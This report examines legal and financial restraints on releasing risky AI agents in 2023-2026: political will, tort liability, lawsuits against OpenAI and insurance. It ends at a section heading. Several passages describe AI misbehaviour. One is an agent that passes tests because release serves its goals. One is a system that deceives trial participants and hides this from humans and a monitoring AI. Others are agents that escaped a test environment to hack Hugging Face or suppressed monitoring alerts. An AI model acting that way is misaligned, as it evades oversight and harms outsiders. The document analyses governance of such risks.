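# Restraints on risky AI agents that last when governments lose interest

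## What a brake on AI deployment is, and how political support for one has swung

An AI agent is a computer system that makes a plan and carries it out with little human supervision. It can write and run code, send messages, spend money and operate other software. A few companies, called frontier developers, train the most capable general-purpose AI models and largely decide for themselves when agents that run on those models are ready for customers. Some researchers think that a sufficiently able agent with goals its makers did not intend could do enormous harm, and could even take control of the future away from humans. Partly for that reason, governments began considering binding safety rules. Their interest rose in 2023, fell in 2025 and partly recovered in late 2026. Companies keep releasing agents when government interest is low, so it matters in practice what, if anything, restrains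 the release of risky agents in those years.

In this report, a *doubtful* agent is one whose developer cannot show that it is safe enough to release. Many doubtful agents would in fact do no harm. A *brake* is any mechanism that makes releasing a doubtful agent slower, more expensive or forbidden. It can be a statute, the prospect of a lawsuit, an insurer's refusal to cover a product, or a large customer's refusal to buy without an outside audit. *Political will* is the readiness of those in power to pass, fund and enforce binding rules. They may do some of these without the others. For example, a legislature may pass a law and take the credit but leave the responsible agency without staff.

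### The incentives that a brake has to outweigh

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divides the case for catastrophe into six premises, each conditional on those before it. The argument concerns systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer real power (research, hacking, strategy, persuasion), make and execute plans to pursue objectives, and understand what they would gain from power over people. The premises are that by 2070: (1) it will be possible and affordable to build such systems; (2) there will be strong incentives to build and deploy them; (3) it will be much harder to build ones that never seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but look attractive anyway; (4) some of those in use will seek power and do great damage; (5) the problem will grow until more or less all of humanity has permanently lost control; and (6) that loss will be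 an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith estimated the probability that all six are true at about 5 percent in 2021 and at more than 10 percent a year later.

Carlsmith gives the premise on incentives an 80 percent probability, assuming the premise before it is true. He uses "incentives" in a wide sense: if people will pay for tables, and flammable wood is the cheapest material, then there is an incentive to make flammable tables, even though nobody wants a fire. So the premise holds if planning agents are useful in themselves or if the most efficient training methods happen to produce them. Most of the remaining 20 percent is the chance that such agents turn out not to be very useful or necessary.

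A brake on AI deployment acts on the decision to deploy and leaves the demand for agents in place. Carlsmith defines deployment as the point where a system leaves the laboratory or test environment and gains real-world influence. Profit, power, prestige, the hope of solving social problems and the fear that a competitor will get there first all encourage deployment. The reasons against it are the poor sales of an unreliable product, the legal, regulatory and reputational consequences of a failure, decision-makers' fear for themselves and their families, and concern for other people. Legislatures, courts and insurers can change the legal and financial incentives, but they have much less influence over the rest.

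Carlsmith thinks that developers' caution and customers' choices would mostly keep clumsy systems off the market, since a house-cleaning robot that kills the cat will not sell. They may not stop a useful agent that behaves well in every test but badly in some situation the tests missed, or one that behaves well in tests because release would serve its goals. A developer may believe that such an agent is safe. Or the developer may suspect that it is unsafe and release it anyway, because the developer keeps the profit while everyone shares the risk, much as with carbon emissions.

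Carlsmith's counterexample is the drug industry, where firms race to be first but safety has not collapsed, possibly because market forces, regulation and liability have raised the minimum standard. Safety failures can be expensive enough for a board to take into account before the next launch. The crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX aircraft, for example, led to an estimated $20 billion in direct costs and tens of billions more in cancelled orders.

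Even a strong brake leaves gaps. As more actors learn to build these systems, some will be beyond the reach of any given court or regulator. A rule about release also doesn't stop an agent from getting out of its test environment on its own. Carlsmith calls this unintentional deployment, and the agent incidents of 2026 made it much less hypothetical.

### Political will from 2023 to 2026

- October 2023: President Joe Biden signed executive order 14110 on AI. Chatham House, the London foreign-policy institute, describes an order that stressed innovation and investment and put minimal binding constraints on model development.
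- November 2023: the British government held the first AI Safety Summit, at Bletchley Park.
- January 2025: Donald Trump revoked order 14110 on his first day back in office.
- February 2025: the same series of summits reached Paris under a new name, the AI Action Summit. Vice President JD Vance said there, "I'm not here to talk about AI safety." For Whittlestone, in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren’t interested*, the contrast between the two summits is perhaps the best illustration of how far interest had moved.
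- July 2025: the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, a vote that Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) counts among the industry's setbacks.
- December 2025: Trump signed executive order 14365, which set up a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws; bills to preempt those laws (to displace them with federal law) followed in 2026.
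- September 2026: Trump and leading AI companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and independent oversight committees. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026), a Czech news report.
- November 2026: Democrats won both houses of Congress, by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, as Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, record.
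- December 2026: on the 3rd, the administration's AI task force met the accord's signatories and set dates for some of its promises.

Even when political support for a brake was at its lowest, it was not low everywhere. Five months after Vance's speech, 99 senators voted not to stop the states from regulating AI, though the Senate had no plan to regulate it itself. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported that six months after order 14365, states were increasingly regulating AI in spite of it.

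The November result is easy to overinterpret. Lau and colleagues cite an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said that AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. But according to Nazzaro and Frazin's *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, the question was only about data centers, which 23 percent called crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called a major factor. CBS News (2026) interpreted its own exit poll as showing that the election was a referendum on Trump, with the economy and the cost of living as prominent concerns.

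Voters also approved limits on data centers in 40 of 41 ballot measures, according to Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026), an analysis by survey researchers. In the researchers' August survey of 1,000 American adults, 65 percent opposed data centers in their communities. When asked why, 28 percent of respondents named the environment, 15 percent the quality of life nearby and 10 percent utility bills. Only 13 percent expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

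So the mandate, as far as polls can establish one, concerns water, noise and electricity more than agents. It may still extend to agents. In the exit poll behind CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), most voters said AI does more harm than good, and the survey researchers argue that Democrats now have an electoral reason to put AI regulation on their agenda.

Congress has begun to pay attention to AI. Lau and colleagues describe a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus with more than two dozen House members from both parties, and a group of business leaders who called for the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. They also report that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against a select panel on AI to protect their own jurisdictions. Fifty-six senators are four short of the sixty needed to end debate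 on most bills, and Trump, who maintains that nobody can slow AI down, can still veto legislation. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, noted that the United States still had no comprehensive federal AI law on December 2.

### Four ways a brake lapses

Repeal is the plainest. Order 14110 took one signature to create and one to end, and it lasted less than fifteen months.

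A rule can also stay on the books while nobody enforces it. This allegedly happened with export controls. According to a New York Times investigation that Lau and colleagues summarize, Commerce Department agents spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company, for suspected chip smuggling, until lawyers for its supplier Nvidia contacted them. The case then went to the Justice Department. Commerce did not put Megaspeed on its trade blacklist until November 2026, after a scandal had put the company in the news. The department says it followed proper procedure. Small budgets can also leave rules unenforced, without anyone intervening. Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Chatham House estimates is less than the major private laboratories spend in a week.

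Federal preemption removes a state's brake by overriding the state's law. No federal statute has yet done this to state AI laws, but the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill of July 2026, would have barred states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. Its Democratic sponsor, Lori Trahan, has since proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

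Dilution keeps a law in force but weakens its requirements. Colorado passed a broad AI Act in 2024. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department challenged it in court, and the state rewrote it before any judge had ruled. The new version, from May 2026, relies on notices to the public. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, complained that it removed "many important safety and testing requirements." Delay can also dilute a law, as when the European Union postponed parts of its AI Act.

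These routes differ in how much effort they take and how much notice they attract. Repealing a statute requires a public vote that somebody has to defend, while an agency can let a file sit without a vote. Colorado's retreat also suggests, but does not prove, that the threat of federal preemption can weaken a state law even if preemption never happens.

### Three questions to ask of any brake

Brakes on AI deployment differ in who can remove them and how quickly. A president can revoke an executive order in an afternoon. Repealing a federal statute takes both chambers of Congress and the president's signature, though a court can also strike it down. Colorado's act lasted two years before the state replaced it. Politicians may be unable to undo a private contract during its term, but the parties can decline to renew it.

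A rule that only a government agency can enforce does little when the agency's head dislikes it. A right to sue lets people outside the agency enforce the rule. Utah's 2026 frontier AI bill would have let whistleblowers sue, so at least that part could have worked without an eager regulator. The bill died in the state senate after the White House called it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026).

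A brake on AI deployment can act before harm, like a required safety test before release, or after it, like damages for an injury. The prospect of paying damages may also lead a company to take care in advance. But on Carlsmith's argument, acting before harm matters more for AI agents than for bridges or aircraft. Engineers made those safe partly by learning from accidents, whereas a power-seeking agent could become harder to stop as its power grew, and in the worst case no functioning court would be left to award damages.

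The September accord is weak on control and enforcement because its signatories can abandon it at any time, and neither the government nor an injured outsider can legally enforce it. It does better on timing. The companies agreed to set up internal teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, and said they would aim to have an independent board committee review compliance by the end of January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the auditors have real access, some of that checking could happen before a release.

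### Where people disagree

Advocates of tort liability want courts to be the main brake, since an injured person can sue whether or not a regulator exists. Advocates of insurance expect insurers to demand precautions as a condition of coverage, because insurers pay for accidents. Others hope for technical standards and outside audits, which could come to define what courts and customers expect of a careful company.

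Others look to the American states or Brussels rather than Washington. At the panel that Keith covered, Matt Schruers, who heads a technology trade association, objected on the industry's behalf that companies need one consistent national approach and that a patchwork of state rules falls hardest on small firms. Still others would use the government's role as a buyer and tester of AI. Whittlestone favors these measures where they really serve goals that politicians already have, such as national security, and would meanwhile argue publicly for AI safety and draft rules for when interest returns.

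Some critics think the search for substitutes for regulation is a mistake, because nothing can replace it and the effort would do more good if it went into winning political will. Others expect every brake imposed from outside the companies to be weak while political will is low, and would concentrate on what a few safety-minded people can do inside them. Chatham House suspects that durable international rules may come only after a crisis, once governments have more to lose from inaction than from cooperation.

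## Tort liability: making courts the main brake

Tort law lets people who suffer harm sue those responsible for compensation. In the United States it is mostly state law, which judges have built up case by case. It covers new technologies automatically, without an AI statute or an agency willing to act, so it is an obvious place to look for a restraint that works while political will is low.

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, makes the most ambitious case for relying mainly on tort liability. His argument starts from economics. Economists call the risk that a risky AI agent imposes on outsiders a negative externality, and their standard remedy is to make whoever creates the risk pay for it. A tax does this well for carbon emissions, because economists can estimate the damage from a ton of carbon dioxide but nobody can trace a particular flood to a particular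 power station. Weil thinks the reverse is true of AI. The risk added by one company's decision is very hard to estimate in advance, so a tax would be hard to set, but when a system does cause harm, people can often trace the harm to that system and to the companies that built and deployed it.

Developers who expect to pay for harm their agents cause have a reason to look for precautions, including ones no regulator has thought of. This matters to Weil because nobody yet knows how to make arbitrarily capable AI systems safe. A regulator can order companies to follow established safety practices but can't easily order them to invent new ones.

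Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024), in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, disagree with Weil about how much tort law can do, but they add that companies can lobby a single federal agency more easily than they can influence many courts in fifty states. Even so, industry groups have long campaigned for "tort reform" to limit what plaintiffs can win.

### One accident under three rules

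A developer's legal risk depends on which liability rule a court applies. In an invented case, loosely based on one of van der Merwe and colleagues' examples, a company releases an agent, and some months later a customer tells the agent to make money. It breaks into a hospital's network to steal bank details and disables a monitor on the way. A patient is injured, and other people lose their savings. Neither the developer nor the customer wanted or predicted any of this.

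Under negligence, the patient has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care, that this failure caused the injury, and that the injury was foreseeable. A court would look at how the developer tested the agent and which safeguards its competitors use. Courts treat a departure from industry safety practice as strong evidence of negligence, and a breach of a safety statute as stronger still. If the developer did everything a careful company would have done, the patient gets nothing.

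The people who lost their savings may have weaker claims. Ramakrishnan (2026) points out in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* that negligence law imposes a duty to avoid purely financial loss only in narrow circumstances, so a court might dismiss their claims even if the developer was plainly careless.

Product liability focuses on the agent rather than the developer's conduct. Under one test, a product is defective if it is less safe than consumers could legitimately expect, as an agent that breaks into hospitals clearly would be. Another test weighs the risks of the design against its usefulness, which is closer to negligence. But the patient must first persuade the court that the agent is a product. Ramakrishnan reports that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, although the European Union's new Product Liability Directive counts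 it as a product. Product liability also covers only what a company sells or distributes. If the agent had escaped from the developer's own test environment and attacked the hospital, the patient would probably have to rely on negligence.

Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities would be the best rule for the patient, who would not have to prove carelessness or a defect. Weil, in *Your AI Breaks It?*, compares AI development to blasting with dynamite or keeping a pet tiger. An injured neighbor can recover damages no matter how careful the blaster or the tiger's owner was. But courts rarely add to the list of abnormally dangerous activities, and they usually refuse to apply the rule to a manufacturer once the dangerous object has left its possession. The activity also has to be uncommon. Ramakrishnan thinks this condition will be harder to meet as more developers release models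 with dangerous abilities.

Of the three rules, only negligence clearly applies to AI developers today. Weil prefers strict liability, partly because it spares judges and juries from deciding what reasonable care means in a highly technical field. It also rewards a developer for finding a new precaution, whereas under negligence a developer only needs to follow the established ones.

Ramakrishnan defends negligence because it can take account of benefits to outsiders. Suppose a developer publishes a model that is good at finding security holes. Criminals use it to attack some systems, and defenders use it to protect many more. Under strict liability, the developer pays for the attacks and receives nothing for the protection, so it may keep a useful model to itself. Weil would pay developers for such benefits through grants, tax credits and prizes, and still charge them for the harm.

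Ramakrishnan also proposes two changes that judges could make without new legislation. If an agent does something that would be a crime or an intentional tort for a person, courts could hold that its developer had a duty to guard against it, even if the loss is only financial. Courts could also treat an obvious malfunction as enough evidence of carelessness to put the case before a jury. In the hospital example, the first change would help the people who lost their savings, and the second would help everyone who sues.

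### Damages too large to collect

Lawyers call a defendant who can't pay full damages *judgment-proof*. A developer with $50 billion in assets loses at most that much, whether its agent does $50 billion of damage or $1 trillion, so the threat of a lawsuit gives it no reason to prevent the extra $950 billion of damage.

Ramakrishnan thinks that strict liability probably does worse than negligence here. Suppose, for illustration, that the $50 billion company faces a 0.01 percent chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe, and that a $4 million precaution would halve that chance. The precaution is worth $50 million to society. Under strict liability, it reduces the company's expected payment only from $5 million to $2.5 million, so the company doesn't buy it. Under negligence, if courts treat the precaution as part of reasonable care, a company that takes it owes nothing and saves the whole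 $5 million, which is more than the precaution costs.

Weil would collect the money earlier, in smaller cases, through punitive damages, which courts award on top of the victim's loss to punish or deter. Courts would award them when an agent does limited harm in a way that suggests it could easily have caused a catastrophe. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial has trouble recruiting volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into joining. It hides this from the humans in charge and from a second AI system that monitors it. One hundred participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, $10 million in total. The jury also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2 percent chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion, an expected cost of $2 billion. Each participant would therefore also receive $20 million in punitive damages.

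Weil's figures leave out one thing, the chance that the small accident happens at all. If it might not happen, courts have to collect more when it does. The rule is:

punitive damages per case = (chance of catastrophe × cost of catastrophe) ÷ chance of the small accident

Suppose that releasing an agent carries a 1 percent chance of an accident that does $100 million of harm, which the developer can pay for, and a 0.01 percent chance of a catastrophe that does $1 trillion of harm, which it can't. The expected harm is $1 million from the accident and $100 million from the catastrophe, so with ordinary damages alone, the developer would pay for about 1 percent of the total. To make it pay for the rest, courts would have to collect an average of $100 million per release in punitive damages. Because only one release in a hundred leads to an accident, each accident case would have to carry $10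 billion in punitive damages, 100 times the compensation.

American courts are unlikely to award that. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court threw out a punitive award 145 times the compensation and said that few awards above a single-digit ratio would satisfy constitutional due process. At a ratio of nine to one, the punitive damages in the illustration fall from $10 billion to $900 million. The developer's expected payments would then be ten times what they are under compensation alone, but would cover only about a tenth of the expected harm.

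Weil acknowledges that courts dislike punitive damages that are high multiples of compensatory damages, though he says some precedents support them. He also acknowledges that plaintiffs must normally prove malice or recklessness to win punitive damages, which they could seldom do in AI cases. State courts or legislatures could drop that requirement. The due process limit on high multiples comes from the federal Constitution, so the Supreme Court would have to be willing to treat near misses differently.

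Weil would also allow the extra damages only to the extent that the cheapest precautions against the small harm reduce the risk of the large one. Suppose the developer could use a cheap filter to keep its agent off hospital networks, but the agent remained just as ready to deceive its supervisors. Large damages for hospital accidents would then lead the developer to install the filter. The accidents would stop, and with them the warnings they provide, but the risk of catastrophe would stay the same.

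A jury would also struggle to estimate the chance of catastrophe. If it decides on 0.01 percent and the true figure is 0.001 percent, the award is ten times too high. Weil agrees that this is a formidable problem, but he says every policy for reducing AI risk has it, since someone has to judge whether the precautions are worth their cost. A jury decides after seeing how a particular system failed, so it knows more than a regulator did before the release. That is a fair answer to people who prefer regulation, but it doesn't make the estimate any more reliable, and a developer will find it hard to plan around a penalty that could be wrong by a factor of ten.

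### Centerpiece or gap-filler

In his August 2024 essay, Weil was replying to van der Merwe and colleagues, who had argued on the legal website Lawfare in May that tort law should play a secondary role. They thought it could fill the gap until regulation arrives and support regulation afterwards, but that if society had to choose between the two, it should probably choose regulation. They doubted that damages could deter catastrophes larger than a company's assets, which is the problem Weil's punitive damages address. They also worried about companies that underestimate the danger, because these are the most likely to go ahead with a release, and the fear of lawsuits won't stop a developer that sincerely believes its agent is safe. Weil answers that the law could require developers to carry liability insurance, which would make the release depend on the insurer, a more cautious party.

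The other main worry was that tort law develops slowly. Judges make it only when cases reach them. A claim can take years, sometimes decades, to get from filing to final judgment, and most viable claims settle before then, so they produce no precedent. Weil answers that legislatures should write the liability rules in advance, because companies respond to the liability they expect. He says plainly that he is not arguing for putting his plan into effect through judge-made law.

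Weil's plan relies on strict liability, punitive damages without proof of malice, and compulsory insurance to make tort law strong enough to be the centerpiece. He expects most of this to come from legislation, which is a major limitation when legislatures have lost interest. A single state could act alone, which is easier than getting Congress to act, but it would still need political will. Without new legislation, mostly ordinary negligence remains, and van der Merwe and colleagues' description of tort law as a gap-filler fits better than Weil's.

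Weil names further limits in *The limits of liability* (2024). Some dangerous conduct causes harm too indirectly for a court to trace. For example, publishing technical details can help competitors catch up, which makes everyone hurry. A foreign developer with no American assets can ignore an American judgment, and governments are often immune from suit. Weil also concedes that liability can do little about a catastrophe that isn't preceded by smaller accidents. The formula above shows why. If the small accident had a 0.1 percent chance instead of 1 percent, the punitive award would have to be $100 billion, which might itself be more than the developer could pay.

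Ramakrishnan, who co-wrote the Lawfare article, has since become more pessimistic about relying on liability alone. In his 2026 article, he calls this approach inadequate and partly perverse, because a developer that investigates its agent's dangers creates evidence for future plaintiffs, so the safest course for its lawyers may be to avoid investigating. This is a serious problem because society currently depends on developers to discover these dangers. Ramakrishnan concludes that outside regulators or neutral experts need the power to check for them.

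### What the lawsuits have tested

Most of the suits so far concern chatbots that allegedly encouraged suicide, violence or delusions. These suits still show how courts handle the problems that an accident involving an AI agent would raise, beginning with causation.

In a typical chatbot case, a human decision comes between the model and the harm, and OpenAI has built its defense on that. Matt and Maria Raine sued the company in August 2025 over the suicide of their 16-year-old son, Adam. OpenAI replied that Adam's own misuse of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to the harm (Hindustan Times, *From murders to suicides*, 2026). Survivors and victims' families have also sued OpenAI over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University. OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*,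 2026). In October it added that ChatGPT is not a product and that a chatbot is not liable for the criminal use of factual information (Field, *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*, 2026). The plaintiffs amended their complaints, and on November 25 OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss the amended versions too (Mathur-Ashton, *OpenAI Says Amended FSU Shooting Claims Still Fail*, 2026).

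An agent that acts on its own gives the developer less room for this defense, since no person chose to do the harm. A California law, Assembly Bill 316, also bars defendants from escaping liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. The harder problem may be finding out who was responsible. A person whose bank login is stolen may never learn that an agent stole it, let alone whose agent it was. There may also be others between the developer and the victim, such as a company that modified the model, another that hosted it and a customer who gave it a badly worded instruction.

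Delay has also been a problem. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a suit against the chatbot company Character.AI. Ramakrishnan sees the ruling as early evidence that plaintiffs hurt by egregious chatbot behavior can get their claims to a jury. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle *Garcia* and four related cases. The settlement spared the families a trial, but it also meant that these cases would produce no verdict and no appellate ruling for other judges to follow.

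California's state courts have joined many suits against OpenAI in one coordinated proceeding. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, count five new private suits against the company on October 13 and 14 alone. Another suit that month, brought by the parents of Bowen Wan, shows how far courts can fall behind. Wan, an Amazon engineer with epilepsy, died in February 2026 after ChatGPT allegedly planned her withdrawal from her medication. By the time her parents sued, OpenAI had removed the model in question, GPT-4o, from its consumer app, according to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026).

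A lawsuit can influence a company even before the case ends. The Raines allege that OpenAI moved GPT-4o's launch forward to beat Google by a day and squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into a week. Nobody has proved this in court, but companies don't want such allegations in the news before a launch. Ramakrishnan cites research suggesting that reputational damage from litigation deters companies more than the money they may lose.

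The near misses that most worry Weil often leave nobody with a reason to sue. If an agent escapes from a test and the developer catches it in time, nobody is injured. If it breaks into another company's systems, that company may prefer to settle quietly. State attorneys general can fill part of this gap, because they sue on behalf of the public and don't need an injured client.

California sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, after OpenAI models broke out of an isolated test environment in July and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Attorney General Rob Bonta accuses OpenAI of failing to secure and monitor its tests and of creating a public nuisance, meaning conduct that endangers the community. He called the attack one of 80 known incidents, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI responds that the suit singles it out over a problem that every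 major AI lab has identified.

Bonk (2026), in *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, reports that the state wants monitoring, secure testing and civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation, the penalties would total only $200,000. The state's other demands are more serious, and include making OpenAI give up any profits from the practices the state calls risky, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI would then pay a significant amount for a near miss, though a court would base the amount on OpenAI's profits, whereas Weil would base it on the size of the catastrophe that OpenAI had risked.

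Other states have also sued OpenAI, starting with Florida in June and followed by eight more on October 14. These suits are mainly about deceptive safety claims and harm to children, but Bernard and Hendrix note that the October complaints also bring up rogue agents, and that Iowa added a separate claim about how OpenAI tests autonomous agents. In the boldest request so far, Florida's attorney general asked in September for a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety guardrails, according to Hindustan Times' *How Florida Took the Lead in Battling Big Tech* (2026).

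The state suits also support part of Ramakrishnan's worry about evidence. The eight states used OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack. Bonta used its October disclosure that agents working inside the company had suppressed monitoring alerts. The Wans' lawyers used the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rulebook for its models, to argue that the company knew how to impose a firm limit on medical advice because it had imposed one on copying copyrighted text. A developer's lawyers could easily conclude that its next incident report should disclose less, although none of these plaintiffs did anything improper and an open company may look better to a jury than a secretive one.

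### Bills to widen or limit liability

Congress could strengthen this brake or remove it. The AI LEAD Act, a Senate bill from 2025, would let people sue AI developers in a federal action modeled on product liability. It would avoid the argument over whether software is a product, since Congress would create the right to sue directly. The RISE Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced the same year, would instead protect developers from some suits over AI tools used by professionals such as doctors and lawyers, if the developers published certain information about their models.

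Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a broader exchange. Private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, would certify developers that volunteered. Certified developers would gain protection from tort liability when customers misuse their models. If courts read "misuse" narrowly, a developer would still be liable for harm that no customer intended its agent to cause. Under a broad reading, the badly worded instruction in the hospital example might count as misuse and protect the developer.

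Van der Merwe and colleagues oppose any unconditional shield like Section 230, the 1996 law that protects websites from liability for what their users post. They are more open to conditional shields such as Ball's, but they warn that a company that can earn immunity by meeting a standard has little reason to exceed it. This is a particular problem for AI agents, because the science of making them safe is immature. But a conditional shield could also lead developers to accept outside checks they would otherwise refuse, and in years without regulation those might be the only checks.

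### Who can remove it, who can use it, and when it acts

A president can't revoke state tort law, and it doesn't lapse if agencies neglect it. Congress can override it, either with a liability shield or with a preemption law that doesn't preserve ordinary state claims. So far the difficulty of passing federal laws has protected it, because a Congress that can't agree on AI safety rules also has trouble agreeing on immunity. State legislatures can cut back their own tort law too, but a developer that wanted protection everywhere would have to persuade the legislature in every state where its agents might hurt someone.

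Tort law is well enforced when someone has suffered an injury that courts recognize and can find out which company's agent caused it. For near misses, enforcement depends on attorneys general, who are politicians with their own priorities. Relying on them is still better than relying on Washington. Florida's Republican leaders have taken on the AI companies despite Trump, and so has California's Democratic attorney general, so the two suits don't depend on the same party staying interested.

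The weakest point of tort liability is timing, because damages come only after harm. The prospect of damages restrains a release only if the developer expects to be sued, to lose and to be able to pay. That threat may make a company fix an agent that steals from bank accounts, but it gives much less protection against one that behaves well until it can do something far worse. Florida's injunction would be an exception, since it would restrict OpenAI before the next model hurt anyone. But a judge would first have to decide what counts as an adequate guardrail, and courts usually rely on industry standards and expert witnesses to decide that.

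## Insurers as private regulators

After somebody gets hurt, a court decides how careful the developer should have been, but an insurer has to form an opinion beforehand because it sets its price before it knows what it will have to pay. Under a liability policy, the insurer promises to pay the damages that the policyholder owes other people, in return for a fee, called the premium, and often some influence over how the policyholder behaves.

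Insurers have used this influence for more than a century. Fire insurers founded the National Fire Protection Association in 1896, and American states and cities still turn its model rules into law, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026) from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. A lack of insurance can also stop an activity. In 2012 the United States and its European allies reduced Iran's oil exports by cutting off liability insurance for tankers carrying Iranian crude, since nearly all major oil ports turn uninsured tankers away.

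### How an insurer could restrain a developer

Suppose a developer wants $1 billion of cover for damage its new agent might do to outsiders. (The numbers are invented.) The insurer first prices the risk. If it estimates a 1 percent chance each year of paying the full amount, its expected cost is $10 million a year, and it might charge $15 million to allow for its expenses and uncertainty in the estimate.

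The insurer's engineers then inspect the company and find that nobody monitors the agent during long tasks, so the insurer raises its risk estimate to 3 percent and the premium to $45 million. A monitoring system that costs $5 million a year would bring the premium back to $15 million. The developer buys the system and saves a net $25 million.

The insurer can also attach conditions. The policy might require a person to approve every payment the agent makes, and the insurer could then refuse to pay a claim if the developer had switched that check off. If the inspectors think the agent is too dangerous to insure at any price, the insurer can refuse to cover it. But a refusal stops the release only if a law, a customer or an investor requires the developer to have insurance.

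Developers have little reason to insure voluntarily against a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway, since most of the payout would go to victims they could never have paid. Supporters of using insurance to restrain risky AI therefore usually want governments to make it compulsory. Developers would then have to budget each year for part of the cost of a remote disaster, through their premiums.

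### Moral hazard

Insurance also gives a developer a reason to be less careful. Suppose an uninsured developer faces a 2 percent yearly chance of a $100 million accident and can halve that chance for $600,000 a year. The precaution saves it $1 million a year on average, so it pays for it. Then it buys a policy with a $5 million deductible, which means it bears only the first $5 million of a loss. The precaution now saves it only $50,000 a year on average, so it drops the precaution. Economists call this moral hazard. The insurer can correct it by charging careful companies less, but only if it can tell which companies are careful.

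The evidence from other industries is mixed. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) collects some of it. Insurance for small, frequent pollution sometimes seems to have made companies more careless, but insurance for rare, severe pollution, such as oil spills, seems to have reduced harm. American drivers who let their insurers monitor them for a possible discount became 30 percent safer, although they were already safer than average when they signed up.

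### When insurers reduce harm

In his article, Trout tries to predict which effect will be stronger. He works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup that sells insurance, audits and certification for AI agents. Its chief executive, Rune Kvist, was an early Anthropic employee, according to Fortune (2025). AIUC did not fund Trout's research, but it could gain a lot of business if governments followed his recommendation and required frontier developers to buy insurance.

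He first asks what already makes developers less careful than they should be. If liability worked perfectly and everyone were rational, insurance could only make things worse by adding moral hazard. Insurance can therefore reduce harm only where it corrects an existing distortion.

Trout finds several problems in frontier AI besides developers' inability to pay for a catastrophe. Companies race for market share. Each does too little safety research because it is expensive up front and its results help competitors. One company's disaster could ruin the whole industry's reputation, but no single company has enough reason to prevent that. Founders also tend to be overconfident. The company willing to build the most powerful agents fastest is probably the one that most underestimates the danger, much as the winner of an auction is often the bidder who most overestimated the object's value. Van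 der Merwe and colleagues thought lawsuits could not deter this kind of developer. An insurer could restrain it, because the insurer's price doesn't depend on how safe the developer believes its agent to be.

These distortions matter most for rare, severe accidents that hurt outsiders, because outsiders, unlike customers, can't put pressure on a company by no longer buying its product. One of Trout's examples is a model that escapes during testing, copies itself to other servers and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face attack of the following July partly fit this description.

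The second step is to ask how much of this potential insurers would realize. Trout thinks that depends on four things:

- The policyholder. Large companies keep records that an insurer can examine, and one large policy justifies an inspection that many small ones don't. Industry insiders told Trout that policies above about $100 million get a disproportionate amount of attention.
- The risk. With common accidents, an insurer can sell a little cover and learn from the claims. With catastrophes, the first claim could ruin it, so it has to study the risk in advance or stay out. Insurers do badly with harms that take decades to appear, such as asbestos poisoning.
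- The insurer. Specialists usually do better than generalists, and the best record belongs to mutuals, which are insurers owned by their own policyholders.
- The market. An insurer that pays for safety research in a competitive market helps its rivals, who can then offer the safer customers a lower price. A single insurer keeps more of the benefit.

However, a single insurer that covers the whole industry can keep claims down by keeping industry standards low, because courts judge negligence largely by industry practice. Trout recognizes this, and says strict liability would work better with insurance. He also expects the problem to shrink if insurance is compulsory, because the insurer would keep its customers even if the risk fell almost to zero. But under today's negligence rule, his preferred insurer could initially have a reason to oppose some of the precautions he wants it to spread.

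### Two kinds of compulsory insurance

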